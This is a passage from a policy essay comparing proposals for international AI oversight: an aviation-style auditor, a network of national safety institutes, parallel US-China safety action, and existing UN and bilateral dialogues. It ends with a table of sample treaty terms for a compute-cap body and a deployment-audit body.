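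An AI body on this model would leave the continuous work to national regulators, which is its main attraction for governments worried about an unlimited mandate. It would also have weaknesses that ICAO does not. Aviation auditors can compare a regulator's work with decades of agreed engineering standards, but AI has few such standards. Trade restrictions would not affect a system that a developer uses only inside its own company or that a state uses in its armed forces. Few countries would stop buying AI products from the United States or China if either failed an audit, so the penalty would mostly threaten states that build less dangerous systems.

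### A network of safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues prefer a network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Under their proposed treaty, the institutes would set a compute threshold and evaluate models above it at intervals during development. Testers could examine a model's internals as well as its answers. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused.

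The institutes could also ask a developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks stay below a set level. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. Unlike several other proposals, this one has no exemption for an international research project, so a jointly run laboratory would face the same audits as a private one.

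Unlike an aviation-style auditor, this network would judge actual models. But Scholefield and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and complete, and Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also leave the institutes to interpret "unacceptable", so the network's task is undefined where its decision has the most serious consequences for a developer.

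States would remain responsible for enforcing a pause, and the proposal sets no penalty for a state that refuses. An institute might be able to examine the most sensitive parts of a model only if the developer is in its own country, so the other institutes would have to trust its results. If the American institute approved an American model and the British one disagreed, the treaty would need a rule for deciding between them. The rule might let two other institutes repeat the test under the American institute's security rules and keep the pause in force until they finish.

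The evaluations also take place during development, but much of the danger in deployment comes from later changes. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that companies report harmful incidents, but mainly to build support for a treaty. A drafter who adopts their network for deployment should require new evaluations after release and specify what triggers them.

The existing network of institutes, founded in November 2024, did not include China, which is a practical difficulty. China has no official national institute, although Scholefield and colleagues cite research that identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work.

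### National action in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks binding agreements between the two countries are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Their officials and researchers would share methods for testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and explain how their countries regulate AI. Sheehan would give an adversary a technique that made its models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

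His case is strongest for risks that both the US and Chinese governments already want to avoid, such as a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen. Neither government needs a concession from the other to test for that. Sheehan notes that China already requires developers to register and test many models. The United States has shown that it can act quickly too. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two new models, and that Anthropic withdrew one of them from the public until the government relaxed the order.

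Parallel action creates no mandate that could grow or lapse. It also gives nobody the right to check what either country does, and sets no response if one of them stops testing. Sheehan answers that technical talks reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. The talks probably do reveal this, but a government can understand a danger and still accept it to stay ahead. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a "bonus" and concedes that his approach might not be enough.

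MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the exchange even further from enforcement. They oppose bargaining over export controls or open models and think any wider forum should stay strictly non-regulatory. They cite a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled after the United States sent technical experts and China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials. By contrast, Chris McGuire, a former American official, would seek some constraints on both countries' AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines.

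A crisis mechanism seems the most useful addition, because it requires little trust and both countries have an interest in learning quickly that an escaped system was an accident rather than an attack. Each government would still be responsible for enforcement.

### Where governments stand

The United States and China agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI after their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026. After another summit that September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As announced, the arrangement consists of communication and talks, which makes it much closer to Sheehan's proposal than to an inspectorate.

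China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and officials at a G7 meeting in 2026 discussed a US-led coalition to shape AI rules. If these rival bodies each attract their own members, a developer could face two sets of standards, and neither body could certify the regulators of the other's leading power. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding, but it relies on its members to supervise developers and creates no international inspectors.

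The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve three-year terms and publish a yearly assessment of the evidence. The Assembly told the panel to make its reports "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a risk but not order anyone to reduce it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss policy. Its meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

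Neither UN body may inspect a company, punish a state or deal with military AI. Governments would have to write a new mandate before either could enforce a deployment rule. The Security Council could impose binding measures if it decided that an AI system threatened international peace, but the United States and China could each veto them.

### Sample terms for two bodies

The terms below assume one body for the training cap and another for deployment. The first would employ people who can count chips and trace cables. The second would audit regulators and repeat some of their tests, because the 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of checking only procedures.

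The deployment body could be fairly small. If it audited each of 40 member states every two years, with teams of six staying ten working days, it would need 1,200 person-days in the field a year, which 12 auditors could cover at 100 days each. Another 30 evaluators could repeat 200 tests a year, at 30 person-days per test, enough to cover about one in seven of the 1,440 yearly updates in the earlier example.

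The numbers in the table are starting points for negotiation.

| Choice | Sample term | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty: training cap | Count declared chips and examine their outside connections every three months; measure FLOP once a technical panel certifies a meter | Inspectors can start with methods that exist | A count does not reveal what the chips are computing |
| Duty: deployment | Audit each national regulator every two years, repeat a sample of its tests, and pass serious incident reports to all members within a day | National regulators can follow constant changes more closely than a distant body | A regulator can pass its audit and still approve a dangerous model |
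| Means: training cap | Each state pays its first year's contribution and lists its large data centres when it ratifies; inspections begin once enough states have done so | The duty does not start before the money and access | Large states can delay the start by holding back |
| Means: deployment | 12 auditors and 30 evaluators, with access to regulators' files and to the sampled models; members must fund any added task | The staff match the listed duty | Six in seven updates get no international check |
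| Term: training cap | No end date; from the third year, members vote at least yearly on conditions for relaxing the cap | A failed negotiation does not end the cap | States that like the cap can reject every version |
| Term: deployment | No end date for audits; each required safety test expires after five years unless members renew it | Systems stay in use, but tests become outdated | Companies may delay compliance in the hope that a test lapses |
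| Renewal vote: training cap | None needed; two thirds of members can close the body, with a year to finish open cases | One state cannot close it after a finding against that state or an ally | The United States and China may refuse to join a body that can outvote them |
| Renewal vote: deployment | A simple majority can renew a test; closing the body takes two thirds | A useful test should be easy to keep | Outvoted states may keep the rule on paper and ignore it |
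| Response: training cap | After a confirmed breach, all members stop selling the violator AI chips and chip-making equipment; heavier measures are optional | The first step needs no vote | It does not stop a run on chips the violator already owns |
| Response: deployment | Publish failings at once; after a year without repair, withdraw the state's certificate and restrict trade in its AI products | Regulators get time to improve, and companies have a reason to press them | Members are unlikely to cut off a leading AI power |
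| Power to revise: training cap | The cap falls by two thirds each year to a floor of 10^23 FLOP unless two thirds of members choose another level between 10^23 and 10^24 | Inaction does not loosen the cap, and parliaments know its range | Better algorithms can overtake the floor |
| Power to revise: deployment | Staff may update how a test works; only members may add a new kind of risk or system | Test methods can change in months without enlarging the task | A harder version of a test can ban a model that members meant to allow |
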